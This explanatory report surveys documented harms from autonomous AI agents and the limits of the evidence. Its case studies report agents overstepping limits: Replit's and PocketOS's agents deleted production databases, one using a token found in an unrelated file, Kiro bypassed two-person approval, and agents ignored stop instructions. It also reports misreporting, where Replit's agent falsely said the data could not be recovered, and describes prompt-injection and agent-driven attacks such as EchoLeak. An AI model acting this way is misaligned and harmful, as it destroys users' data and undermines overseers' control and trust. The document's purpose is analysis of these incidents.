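# Evidence on real-world harms from autonomous AI agents: what is documented and how far evidence from other fields can stand in

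## What counts as an agent, a harm and a documented incident

AI agents are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money, while other AI systems only produce text for a person to use. Agents came into wide use in 2025, first among programmers, and by late 2026 people were also using them to handle email, operate desktop computers and shop. Agents with that kind of access can do damage, which raises the question of whether they have harmed anyone and how people would know if they had.

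Harms from autonomous AI agents have been documented. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed events, lists 81 cases up to September 2026 in which an agent running on generative AI (the kind that produces text or code, such as a large language model) acted and a person or organisation was harmed as a result. This count depends on the registry's criteria for an agent, a harm and adequate documentation, and other researchers use different criteria.

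### Agents, chatbots and autonomy

The French data protection authority CNIL noted in *Agentic AI* (2026) that no definition of an AI agent is universally accepted. An OECD survey in February 2026 found around ten definitions, which overlap a good deal. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon study of 695 incidents, defines an agent as a system that takes in its surroundings, reasons about them with some autonomy and acts toward goals that a user has set. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines agents more briefly as AI systems that "accomplish tasks by autonomously interacting with the world".

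If a chatbot suggests a command that would wipe a disk, a person still has to run it, whereas an agent with access to the same computer can run it itself. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) calls this property directness of impact, meaning how far a system's actions affect the world without a human in between. An agentic system also has three other properties. It receives a goal without instructions for reaching it, behaves as though it were pursuing an objective, and makes decisions that depend on one another over time. All four properties come in degrees, so on this account a system is more or less of an agent. For example, a system that needs only a topic to produce a literature review is more agentic than a search engine, which leaves the user to find, read and compile the papers. The paper does not count a factory robot as an agent,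 even though it can run for hours without an operator, because its actions affect only the product it is there to make.

Autonomy, in the sense that matters for harm, is how much an agent does between the points at which a person is involved. The people who deploy a system decide this. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a journalist asked Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, and it bought a dozen on his card for about $31. An equally capable version that could only report back would have produced a list. A record that names the model but omits its permissions and approval steps is therefore little help in explaining an incident. Wang and colleagues found that neither of the two public repositories they drew on records the autonomy level at which an agent ran.

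Researchers who want that information have to reconstruct it from press reports and disclosures. Kumar and colleagues sort events into four levels (assistant, approval-gated copilot, semi-autonomous, fully autonomous) according to the most independent action the system took in the event, regardless of how the product was marketed. Wang and colleagues use only two bands, low and high, because the reports rarely support finer distinctions. They acknowledge that the high band therefore includes both events where a user approved the plan before the agent started and events where a user read a summary afterwards, although the first user could have stopped the agent. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, the handbook for the editors of a large public archive of AI failures, Atherton and McGregor (2026) say that editors should tag an event as involving an agent only when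 the evidence shows consequential action over several steps. Access to tools is not enough, and neither is the word "agentic" in the advertising.

### A short history of deployment

In 2023 Chan and colleagues wrote that systems able to make long chains of decisions in open-ended settings had not yet been widely deployed to the public. Coding agents have since been widely deployed, and the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected include one involving the coding agent of Replit, a software-building platform, in July 2025 and one involving Amazon's Kiro that December. Browser agents such as Operator also arrived in 2025. In 2026 the cases begin to include personal agents: Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which was tidying files on a home computer, and OpenClaw, which had access to a user's email.

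Figures on the uptake of AI agents are weak. The best number in the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?* is that nearly half of respondents to a survey on Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, use AI agents or plan to. That number doesn't separate current users from people who only plan to use agents, and it covers only programmers. The OECD also warns against confusing adoption with maturity. The record of widely deployed agents seems to be about two years long. Wang and colleagues' incidents date from 2016 to 2026, but most of the high-autonomy ones are from the later years.

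### Incidents, hazards and near misses

"Incident" is harder to define than "agent" because different fields use the word in conflicting ways. In aviation, according to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”*, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident is an event that substantially raises the risk of an accident. For example, a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns them.

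*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), the OECD paper that most later work cites, defines an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the "development, use or malfunction" of at least one AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four kinds of harm. These are harm to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. The paper defines an AI hazard in the same words, except that the event or circumstance "could plausibly lead to" an incident. A near miss, meaning an event that could have ended in harm but did not, is therefore a hazard, not an incident. In everyday speech, most people would call a near miss an incident and would think of a hazard as a standing condition,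 such as a wet floor.

Perset and Aranda's clarifications make the definition wider than it first looks. Financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation count as harm to property, and psychological harm counts as harm to health. "Use" includes deliberate misuse, so if a criminal uses an agent to rob someone, that is an AI incident even if the agent worked perfectly. "Indirectly" covers long causal chains, including those in which a person performs the final act.

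Atherton and McGregor draw the boundary differently. In the AI Incident Database, an incident is an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part, and an "issue" is one that has yet to occur or come to light. An event counts as a near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the outcome. Editors record a near-harm incident if a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. The OECD would class the first case as a hazard because the worker's quick reaction prevented the harm. Two catalogues can therefore report different numbers of incidents for the same events without either misreporting them.

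An incident can be documented without being verified. The AI Incident Database holds publicly documented allegations, and its editors do not adjudicate every claim. They ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, which is a sensible way to screen reports but well short of an investigation. Kumar and colleagues require a retrievable source and a verbatim quotation from it, and they note that the quotation proves only that somebody made the claim. Ezell and colleagues point out that the agent's activity logs and written reasoning are nearly always missing, because companies hold them and seldom publish them. As a result, a reader can often be confident that a database disappeared but much less confident about why.

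### Realised harm and demonstrated capability

Even with agreed definitions, a catalogue can mix realised harm, which a real person or organisation suffered, with demonstrated capability, which is proof, usually from researchers, that a harm could be caused, without anyone having suffered it. This distinction is older than agents. *Adding structure to AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, already tracked the two separately. Kumar and colleagues apply the distinction by looking at consequences, regardless of who caused them, so a genuine attack that fails counts as unrealised. They count one research demonstration as realised because the researchers' code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented.

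Three events show how the definitions behave.

In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes. The deletion is realised harm by any of the definitions above, and the agent itself performed it. It is also a no-adversary failure, because nobody was attacking or misusing the agent.

In June 2025 researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that works with a user's emails and documents, send private data to an outsider. They named the exploit EchoLeak. It relies on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system will read and the system follows them. The user did not have to click on the malicious email, although Copilot retrieved it only while the user was asking Copilot for something. M. Pavan Reddy and Aditya Sanjay Gujral, in the title of their paper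 on EchoLeak, call it the first "real-world" exploit of its type in a production system. Kumar and colleagues nonetheless code it as demonstrated, because no source documents harm to a customer. Both descriptions are fair. The product was real and so was the weakness, but there is no known victim. For the OECD this would be a hazard, and under Atherton and McGregor's rules a proof of concept of this sort normally stays out of the incident list. (It is possible that someone used the flaw quietly before Microsoft's customers heard of it. An absence of documented harm cannot exclude that, and it cannot stand as evidence for it either.)

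In the third event, a Meta persona chatbot sent a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment messages that read "I'm REAL" and gave an address where they could meet. He died while trying to travel there. The OECD definition covers his death because it includes harm caused "indirectly". But the chatbot only produced text, and Kumar and colleagues put events in which a human acted on AI output in a separate class, which they exclude from their claims about what agents do. Wang and colleagues include the death in their corpus as a low-autonomy case. They reasonably want a baseline against which to compare more autonomous systems, but 453 of their 695 incidents are low-autonomy, so the total is not a count of harm by autonomous agents.

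### Is a robotaxi an agent?

A robotaxi counts as an agent under most of the definitions above. It perceives the street, chooses its own manoeuvres and carries a passenger to a destination the passenger picked, without a human driver. Wang and colleagues go further and treat a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature, as a high-autonomy agent failure.

Incident catalogues differ in how they treat driving. The AI Incident Database gives an autonomous car killing a pedestrian as an example of an incident, and its editors tag such crashes as "automated driving systems", separately from AI agents. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists "self-driving car" among the search concepts used to retrieve news stories, which are then sorted into incidents and hazards like any others. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has separate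 crash reports for automated driving, and its *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions* defines fields for the version of the driving software. Kumar and colleagues include physical machines in their full catalogue but exclude them from the main analysis, which covers only generative systems.

The choice of which records to count changes the share that involve realised harm. Of the 441 generative-system records in the registry, 140 (32 per cent) involve realised harm. The full catalogue adds 44 records of cars and other physical machines, 43 of which involve realised harm, and two records that do not involve AI. Including these raises the share to 38 per cent because the mix of records is different, not because agents are more dangerous.

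It seems more useful to classify a robotaxi's record by the claim it is used to support. Direct evidence about AI agents comes from AI agents themselves. Adjacent-domain evidence comes from another technology or field, and it supports a claim about agents only with a further inference, called transfer, that what held in that field will also hold for agents. A robotaxi does one task, on roads, with specialised software, while a language-model agent may do hundreds of tasks with whatever permissions its user grants. Robotaxi crash data are therefore adjacent evidence for claims about language-model agents, even if the car is also called an agent.

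### Four claims of increasing strength

Measuring how much harm there is requires a few more terms. An endpoint is the outcome a study or record sets out to measure, such as injury, money lost or data destroyed. When researchers cannot observe the endpoint, they may use a proxy measure, such as the share of test runs in which an agent takes an unsafe action. Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, and it is the denominator of any rate. Aviation has a good denominator because passenger miles are recorded. The AI Incident Database can therefore report that air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970.

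With those terms, claims about harm from agents fall on a ladder with four rungs:

1. It can happen.
2. It has happened.
3. It happens this often.
4. Agents cause more of it than the alternative.

A researcher who gets an agent to delete the database in a copy of a company's system has established the first claim, that an agent can delete a live database. The Replit case is well sourced, and it is enough to establish the second claim, that this has happened. Ten more cases would make the second claim firmer, but they wouldn't establish the third, about how often it happens, without a count of the sessions in which agents had the power to delete such a database. The fourth claim, about whether agents are worse than the engineers they replace, also requires knowing how often those engineers delete databases by mistake. An agent that did so once in every ten thousand sessions might be worse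 than the engineers, or better.

Kumar and colleagues state that their registry provides neither deployment denominators nor comparison systems, so it can support the first two claims but not the others. Collecting incidents more diligently helps with the second claim. The third requires usage data, which are mostly held by the companies running the agents, and the fourth requires measuring how the same tasks go without agents.

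## Damage by deployed agents when nobody was attacking them

The claim that agents have already done damage rests on individual cases, and the easiest to interpret are those in which nobody was attacking the agent. Three of these have enough public testimony to describe in full: Replit's coding agent, Amazon's Kiro, and an agent that a small company called PocketOS ran through the code editor Cursor. In all three, the people who know most about what happened had money or reputation at stake, and their accounts differ on the cause.

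### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with Replit's agent. He was "vibe coding", which means he told the agent in plain language what the software should do and left the code to it. According to SaaStr, the agent had been told not to change anything, but after it queried the app's database and got empty results, it ran destructive commands. This was the production database, the live copy with real data, and it held 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 on companies.

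The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, could not restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself, and SaaStr describes the recovery as successful.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent had deleted production data and that this was "[u]nacceptable and should never be possible". Two parties with opposed interests therefore agree that the deletion happened, which is more corroboration than most agent incidents have.

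Lemkin is the only source for the details. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that he published neither his exact prompts nor the full sequence of events, and it considered "production" a grand word for a quickly built pet project. Accounts also differ on what prompted the eleven warnings in capital letters that Lemkin says he gave. SaaStr's write-up links them to the freeze on changes, but in a news report held by the AI Incident Database, Lemkin seems to be talking about a different fault, a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had made up.

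Replit apps at that time used one database for both development and live data, so an agent working on a draft had access to live data. The freeze was only an instruction, and SaaStr concedes that nothing in Replit's architecture could have enforced it. Replit responded by separating development and live databases automatically and giving the agent access to the company's documentation on rollbacks. It also began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

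### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and uses in-house. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let it make changes to a live system, and customers in one region of mainland China reportedly lost a service for about 13 hours. The Financial Times broke the story in February 2026. According to GeekWire's summary, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

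Wang and colleagues add that Kiro was meant to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, and bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes to production. Last Week in AWS, a commentary site critical of the company, describes the action as a teardown and replacement in CloudFormation, an AWS tool that builds and removes infrastructure.

Amazon gives a different cause, "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and adds that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. It confirms a "brief service interruption" in one of its 39 regions to Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. No customer contacted the company about it, and computing, storage and databases kept working.

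The two versions conflict less than their tone suggests. In its statement, Amazon did not deny that Kiro made the change, and it gave no duration to compare with the reported 13 hours. It rejects the claim that AI was the cause. It also rejects the word "outage", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, although Reuters used that word when reporting a spokesperson's confirmation. The Financial Times had also reported a second incident. Amazon called the claim that this incident affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

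Neither side reports any lost data. The harm was an outage of a minor service, and the case is interesting mainly because its cause is disputed. Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for access to production, which is consistent with its own explanation of the outage.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage their bookings, payments and vehicles. The fullest account of its data loss is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post that the company's founder, Crane, wrote the day after the deletion, before anyone knew the outcome.

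On 24 April 2026, an agent in Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system where developers test changes. It found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which the hosting company Railway keeps a customer's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required an API token, which lets a program send commands to a service, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created that token for adding and removing web domains, but the agent used it to send Railway a single delete command. The command deleted the production database, in nine seconds by Crane's count, and the backups that Railway stored on the same volume.

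The newest backup Crane could still reach was three months old. PocketOS restored from it, so its customers could work again but were missing the last three months of bookings. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their reservations. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

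Tom's Hardware reported that Railway's chief executive later messaged Crane to say the data had been recovered. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the customer has all its data again. Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" against hardware failures and natural disasters, even for customers who haven't set up any backups.

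Railway could restore PocketOS's data because the agent had deleted a whole volume, and Railway keeps snapshots for events at that level. Another small business asked for the same help after an accidental deletion inside its database, in a Railway forum thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. It was told that these were "two very different scenarios".

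The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, lists a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss" but leaves out the later recovery. The 30-hour figure probably comes from Crane's post, which gives it as the time PocketOS had waited to learn whether Railway could recover the data. By then PocketOS's customers were already operating again, on old data. It is unclear how long the outage lasted.

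### Smaller and less certain cases

Two similar cases are less well documented, because each rests on one person's account. Wang and colleagues report that in 2026 an OpenClaw agent began deleting emails in bulk from a Meta researcher's inbox and did not stop despite repeated commands. In November 2026 the law professor William Baude lost lecture notes to an agent and restored them from version history. There is no particular reason to doubt these accounts, since few people would invent an embarrassing story about their own files, but outsiders cannot check what the agents had been told to do.

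Wang and colleagues list two more losses on home computers. Claude Cowork was cleaning up a desktop when a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. Google's coding agent Antigravity was clearing one project's cache (temporary files) when it deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the data from that drive largely failed.

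In two further cases, the damage came through an agent's advice. Advice from an internal agent at Meta led to a data exposure. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) connects a crash of Amazon's retail website to "inaccurate advice" that an agent had taken from an old wiki. Amazon also disputed the Financial Times' reporting on the retail incidents, in a second public correction that Last Week in AWS dates to 11 March. Kumar and colleagues would not count an event as something the agent did if a person carried out the advice.

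In February 2026, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts, rejected a contribution from an agent built on OpenClaw because AI had written it. The agent then searched for information about him and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. The incident involved no deletion or outage. The post was public, so its existence does not depend on anyone's testimony, but the post alone does not show how much the agent's operator had encouraged it.

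The reported deletion of a Swedish television season should probably come off the list. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reported a claim that an agent with access to a production server had wiped the finished edit of a reality show. By 14 October, Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the agent's role as disputed. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, denied it outright.

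According to *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026), TV4 blames human error and a failed backup for the loss. As a result of the loss, *The Challenge Sverige* needs a full re-edit, and its premiere has slipped to 2027. TV4 has an interest in how the story is told, but this explanation reflects badly on the company. On present evidence, an agent did not cause the loss.

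### What caused the loss at PocketOS

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Railway blames a token with too much access and an agent whose interpretation of its task drifted. Ezell and colleagues' framework allows several such explanations to hold at once. They borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where analysts trace an accident's causes from an individual's slip back to the organisation's practices. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups.

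System factors stay the same from one use of the agent to the next. They include the training data and human feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and the scaffolding (the ordinary code that feeds the model inputs and carries out its commands).

Contextual factors are specific to a particular deployment: how the user defined the task and what tools and information the agent had available.

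Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent handled the task. Ezell and colleagues divide them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. The category covers only flaws that an observer can see in the agent's behaviour, so the word "cognitive" implies nothing about a mind. These errors are the most direct cause of the harm, but the system and its context give rise to them.

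Applied to PocketOS in order, the framework gives the following:

1. The agent meets a mismatched credential in staging. This is context, and so far it is harmless. An engineer could have hit the same problem.
2. The agent settles on deleting a volume. This is an error of decision-making, since it could have asked Crane or looked for a fix that destroyed nothing.
3. It finds the domain token and uses it. That a token with such wide access sat in a file within the agent's reach is context. Using it for something other than its purpose is another error of decision-making.
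4. It assumes that the volume belongs to staging alone. This is an error of understanding, a conclusion drawn from too little information. The only evidence for it is the agent's own later explanation.
5. Railway's API carries out the command immediately. This is context. Railway's web dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo the same deletion, but its API gave them no time at all.
6. The backups on the volume become unavailable too. This is also context, but it affects how much PocketOS lost and has no bearing on why the agent deleted anything.

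System factors are harder to identify. Cursor's documentation describes "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from damaging production, but they did not stop this one. The agent also had a standing rule against destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Crane says the agent broke this rule, and the agent's own explanation agrees. But the rule as quoted is about git, and the agent deleted storage through a hosting company's API, so this could equally be a case of an underspecified system prompt, which is also on Ezell and colleagues' list of causes. It is unknown whether anything in the model's training contributed.

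Crane and Railway disagree about what Railway's tokens can do. Crane writes that every token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access, including tokens limited to a single project, and says that PocketOS had created one with the widest access, partly because Railway's process did not make the choice obvious. Both agree that this token could delete production, though Crane says nobody at PocketOS knew that.

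Any one of several changes would have prevented most of the loss. If the token had covered only domains, Railway would have refused the command. If API deletions had come with the 48-hour delay that Railway has since added, Crane could have reversed the deletion the same afternoon. If PocketOS had kept a recent backup somewhere else, it would not have had to rely on three-month-old data. If the agent had reported the mismatch and stopped, the weaknesses in the token and the backups would have stayed hidden.

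Looking for a single cause therefore makes little sense. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) report a similar pattern for agent failures in general, coding 82 per cent of the documented failures in production as spanning more than one layer. The layers range from the single agent to groups of agents, human supervision and the operation of whole fleets. The researchers were testing a framework built from those same layers, so the figure is not fully independent of it.

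### Agent error or poor permissions

Amazon's response to the Financial Times is a short version of the wider objection that these are ordinary failures of access control and the agent is incidental. A good deal of evidence supports this objection. *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week* (King, 2017) recounts how a typo caused a meltdown at an AWS data centre in Northern Virginia in 2017, disrupting numerous companies. No agent was involved, and the failure was much bigger than the loss of Cost Explorer in one region.

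Prisma, which makes database tools, admits that older versions of its software suggested a reset command whenever a database got into a state the software couldn't handle. People followed the suggestion and deleted their databases, and later their agents did the same. At PocketOS, Railway's API treated the agent's request exactly as it would have treated one from a script. On this view, companies should follow existing good engineering practice, such as giving each token the least access it needs and keeping backups somewhere else.

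The main reply is that poor permissions explain why the agent could delete something but not why it tried. A script deletes a volume only if someone has written the deletion into it, so a colleague who reads the script can spot the danger beforehand. The instructions for the PocketOS task contained no deletion for a colleague to spot. Abdelwahab, whose company had good reason to call this a customer mistake, writes that the agent "wasn't told to delete a database" and arrived at deletion as a step towards fixing something unrelated. The Financial Times' sources describe Kiro's plan in much the same way.

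Comparing agents with junior employees is fairer, because junior employees improvise too. Abdelwahab argues that people can tell production from staging and that they stop and ask for help when they realise they have made a mistake, whereas agents tend to keep going. This is plausible as a tendency, but Abdelwahab gives no figures for either group, and people also delete databases.

A stronger argument is that agents make old weaknesses more likely to cause harm. A token with excessive permissions can sit unused in a file for years if the few people who might come across it have no reason to use it, but an agent looking for any credential that works may find it within minutes. None of the accounts of these incidents shows how much more likely agents make such harm.

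The comparison is harder still when the agent had been told not to act. Lemkin says he had told Replit's agent to change nothing. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands. An employee who did that would be in serious trouble. Defenders of the permissions view can answer that a written instruction was never a control, and Crane, a critic of the vendors, agrees. Crane calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing" and wants the limits built into tokens and APIs.

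All of these accounts come from interested parties. Amazon sells Kiro, so it benefits from a finding of user error. Railway wants people who build with agents as customers. Crane had contacted lawyers and had good reason to emphasize the vendors' failings over PocketOS's own decision to store a token where an agent could read it.

The permissions view is mostly right for a company deciding what to fix first, because the company can narrow a token's permissions today but has little influence over how a model behaves. The view doesn't fully explain the outage, though, because an agent with the same misconfigured role would not have caused it if it had asked before deleting. Amazon is right that any tool could have caused this outage, but its statement doesn't explain why Kiro did.

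### The logs that would settle it

The dispute continues partly because the public has seen almost none of the relevant records. Ezell and colleagues list the records an investigator would need and the causes each could reveal. For example, information about tools can reveal only contextual causes, and scaffolding logs can reveal only system causes. Reasoning traces, the text a model writes for itself while it works, can help identify causes in all three groups, as can the record of the agent's actions.

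For PocketOS, the prompts would show whether anyone had asked for a deletion or worded the task in a way that suggested one. What the agent had read before it acted matters more. If that material indicated that the volume served production, the agent went ahead despite the evidence, and the fault lies mainly in its behaviour. If nothing distinguished the staging volume from the live one, much of the fault lies in the information available to the agent.

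The reasoning trace might show whether the agent considered asking Crane or noticed what the token was for. Cursor's logs would show whether its guardrails checked the command and allowed it or never checked it; the two failures would need different fixes. Railway's records could settle the dispute over what access the token had and what PocketOS saw on screen when creating it.

The public instead has the agent's "confession". When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied with a list of the rules it had broken and an admission that it had guessed. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked such a question produces a plausible explanation that need not match what led to the action. The same caution applies to the Replit agent's remark that it had "panicked", especially since that agent was also wrong about whether Lemkin could recover his data.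 Ezell and colleagues warn that even the reasoning a model writes down before it acts does not always reflect the process behind the action, and an explanation written afterwards deserves even less trust.

Rerunning the incident would be more informative. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep the exact model version and settings so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. Investigators could then give the agent the same staging problem a hundred times and count the deletions. One deletion would suggest a rare slip, while sixty would suggest that the agent reliably behaves this way in that situation. Repeating the test with a token that has narrower permissions would show how much harm restricting permissions alone could prevent. Giving a group of engineers the same problem, with the same token in the same file, would directly test the comparison with a junior employee.

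Some of these records do not last long. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, according to Ezell and colleagues, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offer approved customers agreements under which they store nothing by default. Kiro should be the easiest case to investigate, because Amazon makes the agent and runs the service that went down. Amazon describes an internal process for reviewing such events, called Correction of Error, but its public statement gives only the conclusion, without the evidence.

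### The kind of harm so far

Apart from agents that broke into other organisations' computers during tests, the documented damage is mostly lost data, outages and exposed information. Wang and colleagues describe a case of exposure at Lovable, an app-building service whose agent wrote a login check that let in the people it should have blocked. The faulty check shipped in more than 170 apps before anyone noticed. The people harmed often did not choose to use an agent. For example, the rental firms that lost their bookings had bought software from PocketOS and may not have known about Cursor.

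Much of the lost data was recovered, including Lemkin's, Crane's and Baude's, and Amazon could restore the Cost Explorer service. But recovery depended on someone having kept a copy that the agent did not destroy, and the Antigravity user, whose files bypassed the recycle bin, got little back. Other harms cannot be reversed, because nobody can make exposed data secret again, and the matplotlib maintainer can rebut the post about him only after people have read it. Even at PocketOS, where the recovery was apparently complete, the rental firms had spent a Saturday doing emergency work by hand.

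None of these cases involved a physical injury, including the newest, from October and November 2026, which concern a television edit and a set of lecture notes. Wang and colleagues, who took their snapshot of two incident repositories on 17 June 2026, cite deaths, including the suicide of a 14-year-old after a relationship with a Character.AI companion. But those deaths involve chatbots or Tesla's Autopilot, not agents that run commands and edit files.

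Few physical injuries are on record for language-model agents, though the same is not true of self-driving cars. The low number may reflect where people have used these agents more than how safely they behave. The records deleted at PocketOS were rental-car bookings, but a similar deletion at a hospital could injure someone.

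## Harm by attackers who use agents or turn them against their owners

People also use agents to cause harm deliberately. A criminal group or a state can run its own agent against victims, or an outsider can manipulate someone else's agent into giving away its owner's money, data or accounts. Both kinds of attack have caused losses since 2025. It is much harder to say how much the victims would have lost without agents, because thieves and spies were breaking into computers long before they had agents.

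### Agents that attackers ran themselves

The best-known case is a spying operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group the company calls GTG-1002 used the coding agent Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic considers the group Chinese and state-sponsored. It confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, in which the agent extracted login details, system configurations and sensitive operational data. Anthropic does not name the victims or estimate their losses.

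Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the step from scouting a network to breaking into it, and decided which data to take. The company bases its estimate on the number and pace of requests, which peaked at several a second, but it is unclear what the figure is a percentage of. In Anthropic's two worked examples, the agent runs for one to six hours and a person spends two to twenty minutes on review, so people account for between 1 and 14 per cent of the time, but they made a much larger share of the decisions that mattered.

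The agent often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, including credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

The second well-described case is ransomware, in which an attacker locks a victim's data and demands payment to unlock it. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, describes an attack that his employer, the cloud security company Sysdig, considers the first documented ransomware operation driven by an AI agent. Sysdig calls the attacker JADEPUFFER. In late June 2026, the agent broke into one server and used it to reach another that held a live database. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and then deleted whole databases.

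Paying the ransom would not have helped the victim. The agent generated a random key, displayed it once and never stored or sent it, so nobody could have unlocked the records afterwards. It is also unclear whether the attacker could have received the money. The bitcoin address in the note belongs to a working wallet, but it is also a standard example from developer documentation, which a model could have reproduced from its training data.

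Sysdig reconstructed all this from commands it captured on the first server, so some details rest on what the agent wrote. The figure of 1,342 appears in the agent's revised ransom note. The evidence that the agent deleted the databases is fairly strong, but its claim to have copied them first appears only in a comment in its code, and Sysdig found no evidence that it did.

How far the agent acted alone is disputed. Clark's report describes an operation "driven end-to-end" by a language model, but Clark also told CyberScoop (*Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*) that a person chose the victim and set up the servers behind the attack. Sysdig did not see the agent obtain the password for the database server, so a person had probably obtained it earlier. Expel, another security company, stresses in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking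 (yet)* (2026) that a human directed the model and appeared distinctly unskilled. Callahan's *The Ransomware That Runs Itself* (2026) reports that the same attacker later used a second piece of ransomware in the same environment.

The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems*, an index of incidents by the systems and parties involved, lists later reports that attackers used agents to steal personnel records from Taiwanese government systems, medical records from healthcare organisations in Argentina and emergency dispatch records in Taipei. It also lists an intrusion into the network of Thailand's finance ministry. Most of the harm is again to data, but those harmed now include patients and people who had called for an ambulance.

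### Official warnings in late 2026

Until autumn 2026, governments mostly warned of future harm. On 22 September 2026, Martin noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

Two months later the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had observed one. Its 24 November post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents search for and exploit security holes. Developers originally built these frameworks so that organisations could test their own defences. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency found "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organisations in several sectors. Artex, the framework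 getting most attention, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, relays that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold to use later.

The NCSC found that the agents were quicker than human attackers, searched more exhaustively and cost little to run. But it found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, that their tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

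Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), with AI suspected in many of them. The daily rate rose roughly eightfold, from fewer than seven reports to about 52.

On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). Such a warning can cover anything from a failed login to a power cut. It shows that attackers are trying, which matters for preparation, but it adds little to a count of losses.

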